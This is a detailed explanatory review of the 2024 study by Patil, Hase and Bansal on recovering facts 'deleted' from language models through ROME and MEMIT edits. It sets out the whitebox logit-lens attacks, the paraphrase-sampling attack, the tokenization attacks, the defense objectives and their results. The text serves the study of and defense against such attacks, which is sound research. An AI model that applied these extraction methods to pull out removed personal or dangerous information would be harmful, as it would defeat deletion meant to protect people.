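# Recovering "deleted" facts from edited language models: the study by Patil, Hase and Bansal (ICLR 2024)

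## What it meant to delete a fact from a language model by 2023

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, by Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, examines whether a particular fact can be removed from a trained language model. The researchers released it in September 2023 and presented it as a spotlight at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. They found that after an edit to a model's weights had "deleted" a fact, an attacker could often still recover it (up to 38 percent of the time in their main experiment) by reading the model's internal states or rewording the question.

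Patil, Hase and Bansal use "sensitive information" to mean anything a developer would rather a model did not contain, such as personal details memorized from the web, instructions for building weapons, and outdated facts. For their experiments, they chose harmless facts with one-word answers because these are easy to check. Their running example is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

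### From a prompt to the next word

A language model continues text. Given the prompt "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", it first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2's largest version. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that version, and every layer adds something to every vector:

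$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens in the prompt. The term $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately.

The model converts its hidden states back into words only at the end. It multiplies the final hidden state of the last token by an output matrix, which gives one score (a "logit") for each entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, which gives how likely each entry, such as "Spain", is to come next.

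A language model builds up the answer over many layers, using weights that it also uses for countless other prompts. No row in the weights pairs the university with the country, as a row in a database would, so it is much less clear what deleting the fact would mean. Patil and colleagues concede that deletion is "underdefined" for language models.

### Refusing and removing

In 2023, developers mostly kept models from revealing sensitive information by training them to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. For a question about nerve agents, raters prefer a refusal. The alternative is to change the model's weights so that it no longer holds the information.

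Patil and colleagues preferred deleting facts from a model to training it to refuse questions about them. Adversarial prompts could still draw forbidden answers from models that had been through RLHF. They also suspected a deeper problem, that a model trained to refuse may still contain the information. It seemed to them "problematic" for a model to be able to describe how to make a bioweapon, even if it was trained not to. On its own, this is more an intuition than an argument, but it matters in practice because of the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download. An attacker who has the weights can search the hidden states for the answer directly, without getting past a refusal.

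Patil and colleagues also considered the law. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people ask a service provider to delete their data. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, notes that this is quite workable for structured records, such as links in a search index, but that nobody designed it for machine learning. Patil and colleagues doubted that training a model to withhold information about a person would satisfy the regulation. They were more hopeful about editing, but said only that it could meet "potential legal standards".

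The obvious way to keep a fact out of a model is to retrain it without the data containing that fact. Liu says this trivially solves the problem, but it is expensive, and someone first has to find the data, such as every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens. Patil and colleagues made much the same case, adding that checking whether the filtering had worked takes another costly training run. They therefore called model editing the most promising approach to deletion, ahead of any intervention on pretraining or finetuning data. They argued for this claim but did not test it, since none of their experiments used a model trained on filtered data. Later work with such models bears directly on the claim. The cost argument is also weaker for developers who retrain periodically anyway, as Liu observes many do, because they could save up deletion requests for the next run. A wait of some months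 might suit a person who wants an address removed, but it is less suitable when someone discovers dangerous knowledge in a model already in use.

Machine unlearning, an older field, aimed to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model. Patil and colleagues thought it a poor fit for sensitive information, where the problem is an unwanted answer to a question that is harmless in itself. It is also impossible to list every training example that carries a given fact. In Liu's example, the information that Biden is president appears in news articles, books and casual messages. Model editing targets the output instead, changing a few weights so that the model answers one particular question differently.

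### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

The best-known editing method was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model recalls a fact, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored single hidden states from a clean run and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 statements, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, mostly through the MLPs, which is where ROME makes its change.

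Each MLP contains two weight matrices. ROME treats the second, $W$, as a memory that maps a key $k$, which encodes the subject, to a value $v = Wk$, which encodes the stored information about that subject. The edit takes three steps.

1. Find the key. The editor runs the subject's name through the model behind 50 short random prefixes, reads off the vector that enters $W$ at the name's last token, and averages. The result is $k_*$.
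2. Find the new value. Gradient descent searches for a vector $v_*$ that, substituted for the MLP's output at that token, makes the model give the wanted answer. A penalty term holds the model's completions of "Autonomous University of Madrid is a" close to what they were, so that the subject stays a university. No weight has changed yet.
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, while disturbing the existing key–value pairs as little as possible in squared error.

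The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

$C$ summarizes the keys that the layer already handles, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by the key confirms that it works:

$$\hat{W}k_* = Wk_* + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$$

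The edit is called "rank one" because the matrix it adds is a column times a row. For any other key $k$, the edit adds the same vector $\Lambda$ scaled by $(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk$, which is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The method therefore controls precisely what this layer returns for $k_*$, but the algebra doesn't guarantee anything about what the other layers store or how the later layers will process $v_*$ when the question is worded differently.

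ROME's designers built it to write new facts. To delete a fact, Patil and colleagues changed its target, either to raise the probability of a meaningless string ("dummy") in place of "Spain" or to lower the probability of "Spain".

Patil and colleagues also used MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) to write thousands of facts at once. MEMIT computes the hidden state needed at the last of several layers and spreads the change across those layers. With three layers, the first is meant to close a third of the gap, the second half of what remains, and the third the rest. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Patil and colleagues edited layer 6 with ROME and layers 5 to 7 with MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that the two methods also differ mathematically. ROME imposes $\hat{W}k_* =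 v_*$ as a strict equality, whereas MEMIT finds a least-squares compromise between new associations and old ones. A layer edited with MEMIT therefore moves toward the new value without necessarily reaching it.

### How researchers judged an edit

Suppose an editor has told a model that Michael Jordan plays baseball. Researchers would check whether the model now completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball", whether the new answer carries over to a paraphrase such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?", and whether neighboring facts survive, so that Kobe Bryant still plays basketball. To run such checks in bulk, the designers of ROME compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and neighbors for each. An edit passes on the prompt or a paraphrase if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, and on a neighbor if the true answer is still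 ahead. These are Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-J, in percent:

| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary finetuning of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Finetuning taught the model the new answer, but the model then gave that answer to nearly all related questions too. ROME inserted the new answer with little harm to the model's answers to related questions, so people understandably took it for a precise editing tool.

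For deletion, Patil and colleagues used a related measure, the Rewrite Score, which in this case is one minus the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. If an edit lowers the probability of "Spain" from 0.60 to 0.006, the score is 99 percent. In their first experiment the edits scored above 90 percent and lowered accuracy on randomly chosen other facts by less than one percentage point, so by the field's usual standards they had deleted the facts.

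But all of these tests check only the model's final output. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found a reason to worry about that in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they compared the layers that seemed to carry each fact, according to the noise-and-restore method, with the layers where a ROME edit succeeded. The two were essentially unrelated. After accounting for which layer was edited, how strongly that layer seemed to carry the fact explained only another 0.1 percent of the variation in success. ROME worked well even at layers where the fact did not appear to be. They suggested that an edit in one layer can "override" information that accumulates in others, in which case the old fact might still be in the network. They left this as a hypothesis, and Hase and Bansal later wrote the deletion study with Patil.

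Later papers criticized these tests even as measures of a model's output. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, showed that evaluators often fed the model the correct answer's tokens as it generated, a practice called teacher forcing, and cut its output off at the correct answer's length. When the model had to generate its own answer to an ordinary question, ROME's success on one version of Llama 2 dropped from 95.5 to 58.5 percent. *CRANE* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that reasons in text before answering. An edit that labeled a photograph of the UNAM Central Library as Brasenose College, Oxford, passed almost perfectly under teacher forcing. When the model generated freely, its reasoning text identified the UNAM building and explicitly rejected the edited fact. Both papers study edits that insert an answer, so neither measures deletion, but they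 show how much the standard scores could miss.

### The logit lens

A way of looking before the final output had been available since 2020, when a blogger described it in a post about GPT-2 (nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020)). The model's last step converts a hidden state into scores over the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

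$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector and $W_U$ is its output matrix. Softmax then gives probabilities as before. The final hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add, so the formula amounts to setting those additions to zero and reading off what the model would have predicted had it stopped there.

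In GPT-2, the results make a surprising amount of sense. Early layers tend to yield nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, middle layers usually reach a decent guess, and later layers refine it. For example, when the model was completing "aut" in a sentence about GPT-3, its top guess partway through the layers was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". Nostalgebraist argues that the results make sense because each layer only adds to a running vector, so there is little pressure for the coordinates to change from one layer to the next.

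Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for several other model families, and that in one 2.7-billion-parameter model it systematically favored some tokens over others at nearly every layer. Nostalgebraist also cautioned that hidden states probably contain information that no ranking of tokens will reveal. These faults mostly cause the lens to miss facts that are still present, so a fact may remain in an edited model even if "Spain" is missing from the lens's top guesses. If "Spain" does appear near the top at layer 20, that is hard to reconcile with the claim that the edit removed the fact.

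## The attacks that recovered deleted facts

Even if "Spain" is still visible in a middle layer of an edited model, an attacker who doesn't know the answer has to pick it out from the other tokens there. Patil and colleagues therefore let the attacker make a short list of guesses and measured how often it included the deleted answer.

### What counts as recovering a fact

The attacker wants the answer to a particular question, and runs some procedure on the edited model that yields a set of candidate answers. The size of this set is the attack budget, $B$. For $N$ deleted facts, where $y_i$ is the true answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ is the attacker's set of candidates for it, the measure of success is

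$$\text{Attack-Success@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i]$$

The term after the sum is 1 if the true answer is among the candidates and 0 if it isn't. Attack-Success@20 is therefore the share of deleted facts that the attacker recovers within 20 guesses.

Earlier extraction studies had allowed only one guess. Patil and colleagues thought this too strict, and described three situations in which a longer list is enough:

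- **Password attempts.** The attacker can check guesses, like someone trying several passwords on an account.
- **Parallel pursuit.** The attacker doesn't need to know which candidate is right. A harasser with several possible email addresses for someone can write to all of them.
- **Verification by the data owner.** The "attacker" is the person the information is about, or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants to see whether the deletion worked. Someone who had asked for a phone number to be removed would hardly be satisfied to find it among ten candidates.

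These situations suit personal data better than dangerous technical knowledge, where checking a single guess might take a laboratory.

Patil and colleagues also distinguished two levels of access. A whitebox attacker has the model's weights and can read its hidden states, while a blackbox attacker can only send prompts and receive randomly sampled outputs, which OpenAI's paid interface allowed at the time. Both start from a specific question, whereas researchers in earlier work on memorization generated hundreds of thousands of texts and searched them for anything from the training data.

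### Two attacks on the hidden states

Both whitebox attacks feed the edited model the original prompt, "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", and apply the logit lens to the hidden states of its middle and later layers.

The Head Projection attack takes the tokens at the head of each layer's ranking. In the paper's illustration, the top four at one middle layer are "Downtown", "Dublin", "Switzerland" and "Spain", and at a later layer "Madrid", "Spain", "Catalonia" and "Barcelona". By the end they are "the", "a", "Madrid" and "one", so the deleted answer has dropped out of sight. If $D^{(\ell)}$ is the logit lens distribution at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the set of layers the attacker reads, the candidates are

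$$C = \bigcup_{\ell \in L} \text{top-}k\,(D^{(\ell)})$$

For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the attack used the top 4 tokens at each of the 5 layers from 17 to 21, for a total of 20 guesses.

The Probability Delta attack subtracts each token's probability at one layer from its probability at the next, and keeps the tokens with the largest differences. If "Spain" goes from 2 percent to 15 percent between two layers while "the" stays at 20 percent, the attack keeps "Spain" because it rose 13 points, even though "the" is still more probable. In its general form, the attack can also collect the tokens that fall most, since a deleted answer's probability has to fall at some point. On GPT-J, however, it worked best with only the two tokens that rose most at each of 10 layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23), for a total of 20 guesses.

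Patil and colleagues chose these layers and numbers by testing, on 100 separate facts, several ways of dividing up the budget. An attacker with the weights could do much the same by deleting harmless facts from a copy of the model and seeing where they reappear. The list holds at most twenty different guesses, and can hold fewer because neighboring layers often rank the same tokens highly, such as "Madrid" and "Spain" in the illustration.

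### Rewording the question

The Input Rephrasing attack needs no access to the model's internals. It works because an edit made for one wording doesn't always carry over to others. A separate model paraphrases the prompt, for example as "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of", and the attacker samples the edited model's next word several times. Four paraphrases with five samples each give 20 guesses.

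Repeated sampling makes this a much harder test than the usual paraphrase check, which an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one. Suppose an edited model gives "dummy" a probability of 90 percent and "Spain" 5 percent on each of the four paraphrases. The edit passes the usual check on all four, but the chance that "Spain" appears at least once in 20 samples is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

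To create the prompts, the researchers gave the paraphrasing model the complete sentence, including the answer, kept the paraphrases that ended with the answer, and cut off that last word. This is a convenient way to get prompts whose next word should be "Spain", but it makes the attack somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker would have to write the prompts without the answer. That difference doesn't matter for a data owner checking a deletion, who already knows the answer.

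*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) applied both whitebox attacks to models that handle images as well as text, and added another based on how the differences between layers change.

### The experiments

Most of the experiments used GPT-J. The facts came from CounterFact and from zsRE, a set of short questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia. Deleting a fact only makes sense if the model has learned it, so Patil and colleagues kept only facts whose answer appeared in GPT-J's continuation of the prompt. The answer appeared for 34 percent of the eligible CounterFact prompts and 25 percent of the zsRE ones. The model also had to assign the answer a probability of at least 2 percent before the edit. The final samples contained 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE.

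All the answers were single tokens, whereas a phone number or an address would take several. Patil and colleagues suggested that an attacker could extend the logit lens to longer answers by going token by token, but they didn't try it. They also deleted only one fact at a time, reasoning that there was little point yet in studying larger deletions if deleting one fact was difficult.

In the main setting, Patil, Hase and Bansal used ROME to make GPT-J answer "dummy" to the original prompt. On CounterFact, Head Projection then recovered 36.8 percent of the deleted facts, Probability Delta 37.7 percent, and Input Rephrasing 29.0 percent. Head Projection and Probability Delta, the two whitebox attacks, differed by about five facts out of 587, so they did practically equally well. With only one guess, Probability Delta still found the answer 18 percent of the time. Allowing more than 20 guesses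 added little for any of the attacks.

Teaching the model to answer "dummy" favored the defender, if anything. When the edit taught it to answer "I don't know" instead, the whitebox attacks recovered about 55 percent of the facts and the rephrasing attack recovered 33 percent.

The attacks recovered these facts even though the edits had taken almost full effect. When an edit raises the probability of a new answer, the rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase it achieved. In the main setting the score was 99.6 percent, so on average the edited model gave "dummy" more than 99 percent of the probability on the original prompt.

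The attacks did even better in several other settings. All of the edits below taught the model an empty answer, and the figures are percentages with a budget of 20:

| Model, editing method and data | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Input Rephrasing | Rewrite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 36.8 | 59.1 | 13.0 | 99.8 |
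| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 87.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 88.6 | 88.1 | 29.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 28.1 | 34.3 | 5.6 | 99.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 87.0 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 99.95 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 62.1 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 74.6 |

The most striking figure for GPT-J is the 89 percent for MEMIT on zsRE, a setting that the researchers said "totally fails" to delete facts. They offered two possible reasons why MEMIT did worse than ROME. Spreading an edit over several layers might make it easier to attack, or MEMIT might make weaker edits, since on GPT-J it had lower rewrite scores and did less damage to other facts. The GPT-2 XL results are evidence against the second explanation, if the rewrite score measures an edit's strength. MEMIT scored 99.95 percent on that model, slightly higher than ROME, and the whitebox attacks still recovered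 nearly 90 percent of the facts. But the rewrite score only describes the final output, so MEMIT's edits could still have been weaker inside the network.

The Llama-2-7B figures need more caution. In the first version of the paper, Patil and colleagues noted that ROME was "not as effective" on this model as on GPT-J, even after they adjusted its settings. A rewrite score of 74.6 percent means that, on average, about a quarter of the probability on the original prompt still went to tokens other than the intended one. Some of the recovered answers may therefore never have been removed from the model's output. Neighborhood damage, the harm to what the edits were supposed to leave alone, was also higher, at 15 points compared with 4 for GPT-J.

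### The ceiling and the missing floor

A figure like 37 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how well the same attack would work on an unedited model and on one that had never learned the fact.

Patil and colleagues didn't set out to answer the first question, but their appendix contains the numbers needed. They also tried deleting CounterFact facts from GPT-J by ordinary finetuning, with a limit on how far each weight could move. With two of their deletion objectives, this changed almost nothing. The rewrite scores were 0.17 and 0.00 percent, and accuracy on other facts hardly moved. Against these models, Head Projection succeeded 99 percent of the time, Probability Delta 97 percent and Input Rephrasing 76 percent. The researchers list these rows among their finetuning results and don't call them a baseline, but they can be read as a ceiling for what each attack can find when the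 fact is still fully there.

The ROME edit made most of the facts inaccessible to these attacks, cutting whitebox recovery from nearly 100 percent to under 40. The rephrasing attack recovered less, at 29 percent, but it could find only 76 percent of the facts even before the edit. As a share of its own ceiling, each of the three attacks recovered between 37 and 39 percent.

The floor for the attacks' success rate is harder to establish, because Patil and colleagues don't report how often 20 guesses would succeed on a model that had never learned the fact. In their running example, the guesses would probably succeed quite often, because the prompt contains the word "Madrid". A model that knew nothing about the university could still connect Madrid with Spain, and "Spain" would then appear in its middle layers whether or not the edit had removed the intended fact.

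This problem affects much of CounterFact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. To look for clues in names, they prompted the model for the country or city in which a name is common. To look for clues in the wording, they replaced the subject with something generic, such as "she" or "it". They flagged a prompt if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens in either test, which was true of 510 of the 1,209. They also estimated from Wikipedia page views that about 365 of the facts concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized. Some prompts practically give the answer away, such as one that ends "professionally plays the sport of ice". GPT-2 XL also completed a prompt about the citizenship of "Hirashima Hideyoshi", an invented person, with "Japan".

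Their test was loose and used a model other than GPT-J, so these figures can't be subtracted directly from the 37 percent. They do suggest that the floor is well above zero, and that the model could have inferred some of the "recovered" facts from the prompt. A direct control would run the same attacks on prompts about invented universities and people, and count how often the plausible answer appears among the 20 candidates.

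Guessing could explain more of an attack's success for some facts than for others. A person's name may hint at their nationality, but it gives no clue to their phone number. If the correct phone number appeared among 20 candidates, it would almost certainly have come from the model's memory. Results for one-word answers don't show how often the attacks would recover information like this.

### Why the answer was still there

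Patil and colleagues often saw a deleted answer among the likely tokens in intermediate layers before it disappeared at the last one. This fits the idea that the edit leaves the old fact in place and something later in the network suppresses it. The position of the edit also fits, because ROME changed layer 6 of GPT-J, while Head Projection read layers 17 to 21. The model therefore still produced "Spain" in layers after the edit, through some computation that the edit had not blocked.

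But a token's probability can rise and fall for other reasons. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that in all the models it studied, the neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens are most concentrated in the final layers, so some late suppression is normal even without an edit. The association that survived the edit could also be the one from "Madrid" to "Spain", which has nothing to do with the university.

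Later studies support the suppression idea but do not settle it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, because they intervened in the model rather than only observing it. They trained a single mask that switches off the same small part of an edited layer's weights for every fact. On GPT-2 XL, switching off 10 percent of the weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 82 percent of ROME edits and 74 percent of MEMIT edits that were not used to train the mask. If the edits had overwritten the original facts, a single mask would be unlikely to restore so many of them. Holmov and colleagues concluded that the edit produces an exaggerated signal, that attention in later layers focuses on this signal, and that the later MLPs still process the original fact.

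Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found instead that in a version of Llama 3 edited with ROME or MEMIT, some of the later attention modules raise the probability of the old answer, while the MLPs lower it. The disagreement may arise because their prompts mention the old answer before the question, so attention could be copying it from there. For the same reason, their results are weak evidence of how often an attacker who doesn't know the answer could extract it.

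Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, come closest to the original setting because their models include GPT-J edited with MEMIT. Using the logit lens, they found that the original answer lost support in the later layers as the new one replaced it. They caution that this doesn't establish a causal mechanism. All three studies also looked at edits that replace one answer with another, whereas the main experiment edited the model to output "dummy".

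More recent attacks don't depend on knowing the mechanism. Software normally splits a text into tokens in one fixed way, but the same text can be split in many other ways, and anyone running an open-weight model can choose among them. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that across six editing and unlearning methods, 38.6 percent of these alternative encodings brought back the old answer. This is close to Patil and colleagues' 38 percent only by coincidence, since their figure is a share of facts rather than encodings. An attacker can try many encodings of the same question and needs only one to work.

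## The proposed defenses and how they held up

The edits in the main experiment targeted only the model's final output, and the old answer often remained visible in earlier layers. Patil and colleagues therefore tried edits that target those layers too. An editing method such as ROME determines which weights change, but not the deletion objective, which is the quantity that the edit raises or lowers. In ROME, this objective guides the search for the new value $v_*$. The researchers compared six objectives, which they called defenses, three from earlier work and three of their own.

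### Objectives for the final output

The three existing objectives target only the model's final next-token distribution. Empty Response, the defense attacked in the previous section, raises the probability of "dummy" or "I don't know". Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain" without specifying a replacement. Error Injection raises the probability of a particular false answer, such as "Italy". Developers don't want models to give false answers to sensitive questions, so Patil and colleagues included Error Injection only to see how well a false answer hides the true one.

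### Objectives for the layers in between

Two of the new objectives apply the logit lens during the edit. On GPT-J they cover layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28. ROME still changes only layer 6, but that change is now optimized to also remove the answer from these later layers.

The Head Projection objective counters the attack of the same name by pushing the answer out of the top $k$ tokens at each chosen layer. It minimizes

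$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\max\left(0,\; D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(\ell)}_{k} + m\right)$$

where $D^{(\ell)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the logit lens probability of the deleted answer at layer $\ell$, $D^{(\ell)}_{k}$ is the $k$-th highest probability at that layer, and $m$ is a safety margin.

Suppose $k$ is 4, $m$ is 0.01, and the top tokens at layer 20 are "Madrid" (0.30), "Spain" (0.15), "Catalonia" (0.08) and "Barcelona" (0.05). The loss at this layer is $0.15 - 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11$. If the edit lowers "Spain" to 0.03, and "the" moves into fourth place with 0.04, the loss becomes $0.03 - 0.04 + 0.01 = 0$. The objective then stops pushing "Spain" lower at layer 20, so it can stay in fifth place.

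The Max-Entropy objective doesn't refer to the answer at all. It flattens the whole distribution at each chosen layer by maximizing

$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\sum_{y\in V} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. The inner sum, with the minus sign, is the entropy of the distribution. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With only four tokens, probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.91, and four equal probabilities give 1.39. In a flat distribution, the top of the ranking reveals little. The chosen layers include the last one, so a perfectly flat result would make the model continue the prompt with a random token.

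The third new objective, Input Rephrasing, addresses the blackbox attack. It applies Fact Erasure to the original prompt and to five paraphrases at the same time. The paraphrases come from the same model the attacker uses, an advantage a real defender might not have.

### Results on GPT-J

These results are for ROME edits on CounterFact. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of facts that each attack recovered within 20 guesses. Neighborhood damage is the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on prompts with the same relation and answer as the deleted fact, such as questions about other institutions in Spain.

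| Objective | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | Input Rephrasing attack | Neighborhood damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| Fact Erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| Error Injection | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Head Projection | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| Max-Entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| Input Rephrasing | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |

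Max-Entropy nearly stopped both whitebox attacks. It cut the success rate of the Probability Delta attack to 2.4 percent, from 37.7 percent with Empty Response, but left the rephrasing attack's success rate almost unchanged at 27.9 percent. These differences do not appear in the traditional rewrite score, which ranged from 98.9 to 99.7 percent across all six objectives.

The most surprising result came from Error Injection, which edits the model to give a false answer. The whitebox attacks still recovered the true answer almost every time, about as often as from models that an edit had barely changed. On zsRE, though, the Head Projection attack recovered only 20.7 percent of the facts after Error Injection, so inserting a false answer doesn't always leave the true one this easy to recover.

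The Head Projection objective defended much better against the Head Projection attack than against Probability Delta, possibly because of its margin loss. A token can stay outside the top four at every layer while its probability rises faster than almost any other token's, for instance from 0.1 to 3 percent, and Probability Delta is designed to detect such rises.

Patil and colleagues called Probability Delta an "unforeseen" attack because they hadn't designed either objective to resist it. On GPT-J it was only partly unforeseen, since the defended layers include every layer the attack draws its guesses from. The Llama-2-7B results are better evidence that the objectives can protect against an unforeseen attack, because there the attack also used two layers outside the defended range and still recovered fewer than 5 percent of the facts under either objective.

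### The cost in other knowledge

Patil and colleagues summarized their result as a reduction in whitebox attack success from 38 to 2.4 percent "without further damaging model knowledge". For related facts, the claim of no further damage holds when Max-Entropy is compared with Fact Erasure, but not with Empty Response, which is the source of the 38 percent figure. Accuracy on these facts fell by 6.3 points under Max-Entropy, 8.7 under Fact Erasure and 3.8 under Empty Response. Accuracy on randomly chosen facts fell by less than one point under all three objectives.

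The researchers write the overall aim as finding an edited model $\mathcal{M}^*$ that minimizes

$$\text{Attack-Success@}B(\mathcal{M}^*) + \lambda\,\text{Damage}(\mathcal{M}^*, \mathcal{M})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the original model and $\lambda$ expresses how much a point of damage matters compared with a point of attack success. They left $\lambda$ open because it depends on the use, but the table shows how much turns on it. If the threat is Probability Delta, Max-Entropy beats Empty Response unless a point of neighborhood damage counts for more than about 14 points of attack success. For most sensitive information, that makes Max-Entropy the clear choice.

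The best objective is different for a model that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts. Against the rephrasing attack, Fact Erasure is the best usable objective when $\lambda$ is below about 1.2, and Empty Response is the best above that. Max-Entropy is not the best at any value of $\lambda$. The new whitebox objectives are therefore mainly useful for open-weight models, or when a developer worries that the weights might leak.

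### Where the defenses failed

Max-Entropy worked on GPT-J with ROME but not in most other settings. An attacker with the weights can try both whitebox attacks, so the table below gives the success rate of whichever worked better. The last column gives the rephrasing attack's success rate against Max-Entropy. All figures are percentages with a budget of 20.

| Model, editing method and data | Fact Erasure | Head Projection | Max-Entropy | Rephrasing attack on Max-Entropy |
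|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 43.8 | 56.8 | 2.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 46.2 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 42.5 | 72.5 | 39.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 55.6 | 41.3 | 61.3 | 18.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 26.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 52.9 |

In four of these six settings, Max-Entropy was little better than Fact Erasure, or slightly worse. With MEMIT on CounterFact, the two whitebox attacks still recovered 34 and 39 percent of the facts from GPT-J. On GPT-2 XL with ROME, the Head Projection attack recovered only 6 percent against Max-Entropy, but the Probability Delta attack recovered 41 percent. On Llama-2-7B, Max-Entropy stopped the whitebox attacks, but the rephrasing attack recovered more than half of the facts.

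The Input Rephrasing objective failed to defend against the rephrasing attack it was designed to stop. In all seven combinations of model, dataset and editing method that used ROME or MEMIT, the attack succeeded more often against it than against plain Fact Erasure. Patil and colleagues confirmed that the objective worked when the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases as the defender, but it failed when the wording differed at all. In the main setting, whitebox attacks also succeeded more than twice as often as they did against Fact Erasure, with the success rate for Probability Delta rising from 25.4 to 60.7 percent.

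One possible reason is that a single ROME edit has to find one value that works for six prompts, which makes it less effective on each. The rewrite scores on zsRE fit this explanation. With ROME, Fact Erasure scored 94.8 percent on the original prompt, while Input Rephrasing scored only 80.6 percent.

More aggressive edits lowered the success of the rephrasing attack, but neighborhood damage rose to 27.8 points and damage to random facts to 4.7. The appendix reports a similar result for ordinary finetuning on GPT-J with Fact Erasure, which caused 27.0 points of neighborhood damage, while the rephrasing attack recovered 29.1 percent of the facts. Adding the paraphrases cut the recovery rate to 13.1 percent with the same damage. The paraphrases therefore seem to have helped here, unlike with ROME, although they brought no benefit in finetuning GPT-2 XL.

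On their conference poster, Patil and colleagues listed protection against both whitebox and blackbox attacks as an open problem.

### The same objectives on images and text

Patil, Hase, Bansal and three colleagues tested the six objectives again in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*. They built UnLOK-VQA, a set of 500 questions about images whose answers require outside knowledge, and deleted the answers from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images and text. They used LoRA instead of ROME. LoRA is a form of finetuning that trains a small matrix to add to existing weights. They restricted this matrix to rank one, which makes the change similar in form to a ROME edit.

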